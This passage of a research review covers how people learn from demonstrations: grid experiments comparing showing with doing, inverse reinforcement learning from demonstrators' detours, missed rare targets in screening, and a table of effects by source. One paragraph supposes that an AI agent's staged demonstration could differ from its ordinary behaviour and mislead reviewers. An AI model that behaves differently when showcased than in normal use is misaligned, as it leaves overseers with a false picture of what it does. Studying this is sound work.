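A person who demonstrates a task to a learner can change how they perform it, as well as which examples they choose. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study that dates from 2016, compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it.

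In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. Several routes were equally short, but some began with moves that were also consistent with another goal. For two of the goals, some of these routes were clearer than others. In those trials, people who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it (p < 0.001).

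In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which would lose them points. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. They lost no points by making these detours.

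Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which learned the true value of the tiles better from showing than from doing. The algorithm did not model the demonstrator as a teacher, so at least part of the benefit comes from information in the detours that a learner can use without recognising the intention to teach.

An agent that keeps returning to orange tiles looks as if it likes them, although they are merely safe. The algorithm could not reach this wrong conclusion because the researchers had set it up so that only the goal tile could have a positive value. A person who didn't know this might reach it. The study did not test human learners, so it does not show whether people would learn more from the detours or misunderstand them.

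The difference between showing and doing comes from the demonstrator's purpose, and viewers can interpret the behaviour correctly only if they know that purpose. The difference does not come from a limit of the viewer's perception, since both kinds of route are equally visible, or from the task, since the grid, the rewards and the best score were the same for both groups. For overseers, the difference could arise between an agent's ordinary logs and a demonstration that its developer has staged. In a staged run, the agent might, for emphasis, explain each step and ask for approval twice. A reviewer who took this for normal behaviour would expect the agent to do the same in ordinary use.

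### Sorting the effects by their source

The tendency to miss rare failures is the clearest example of an effect with more than one source. An ideal observer, who minimises errors, also needs more evidence before reporting a failure when failures are rare. In the baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. Under the standard model, an ideal observer with the same sensitivity would miss between about a third and a half of them, assuming that people had a false-alarm rate of 2% to 7% when targets were common. The rise in misses is therefore not enough to show a human limit. Wandering attention and giving up the search too early are human limits, and they add misses that the ideal observer would avoid.

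The following table gives the most likely source of each main effect. "Statistics of the task" covers anything that would affect a learner with perfect perception and memory, such as how common failures are or how many labels are wrong.

| Effect | Most likely source | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn little from behaviour that differs only slightly from the alternatives | Discrimination | People learned more about the car from a set for approximate viewers than from one for exact viewers, but it was the best of five sets | Weak |
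| Borderline lines teach people less than random lines | Memory | The low-capacity model predicted this, and lapses of attention alone do not explain it | Moderate, from one experiment |
| History trails help people detect hostile ships | Memory, perhaps also attention | Trails helped in two experiments | Good for the benefit, weak for its cause |
| People miss hostile ships more often when there are more ships | Attention and memory | A clear effect in one experiment | Good for the effect, weak for its cause |
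| Starting with exaggerated differences helps when many features vary | Attention to the right feature | A very large gain with cartoon demons and none with plain lines | Good for such material |
| People who have seen only one strategy expect it every time | Rule of extrapolation, perhaps belief about the selector | Researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, in group averages | Weak |
| A summary that matches how viewers reason improves their predictions | Rule of extrapolation | One task out of two, with the summary on the screen throughout | Moderate for that task |
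| People generalise less broadly if they think a teacher chose the examples | Belief about the selector | The same examples with two descriptions | Moderate, without a measure of accuracy |
| A few wrong labels in a small set distort the rule people learn | Statistics of the task | A simulated learner with high capacity also does worse | Strong in theory |
| People miss more targets when targets are rare | Statistics of the task and attention | 62 comparisons, and an ideal observer also becomes stricter | Strong for the effect, unclear how much is human |

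Effects that come from the statistics of the task should persist with experts, as the prevalence effect seems to in the studies Caruso and colleagues combined. An expert who knows a system's history can sometimes see that a label is wrong or that the examples leave out a kind of failure, but this knowledge comes from outside the examples.

Better displays should help most with effects that come from memory. They probably won't help much when people extrapolate by the wrong rule or misjudge why somebody chose the examples. Experience may help with attention, since experts usually know which features matter. It may also reduce the harm from borderline examples if experts judge by a rule they can state. However, Patil and colleagues tested only online workers who were new to the task.

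Several of these expectations still need a direct test, and one experiment could check two of them. It would teach people with borderline examples only, showing the examples side by side to one group and one after another to a second group. Half of each group would also be told that the trainer had picked examples from just either side of the boundary. If the side-by-side display removed most of the harm from using only borderline examples, memory would be the main cause of that harm. Telling people how the examples were picked might help even when they see them one after another, because they could then place the boundary halfway between the examples. With that explanation, people might learn very well from the borderline-only set, which taught them worst in the line-sorting experiment.
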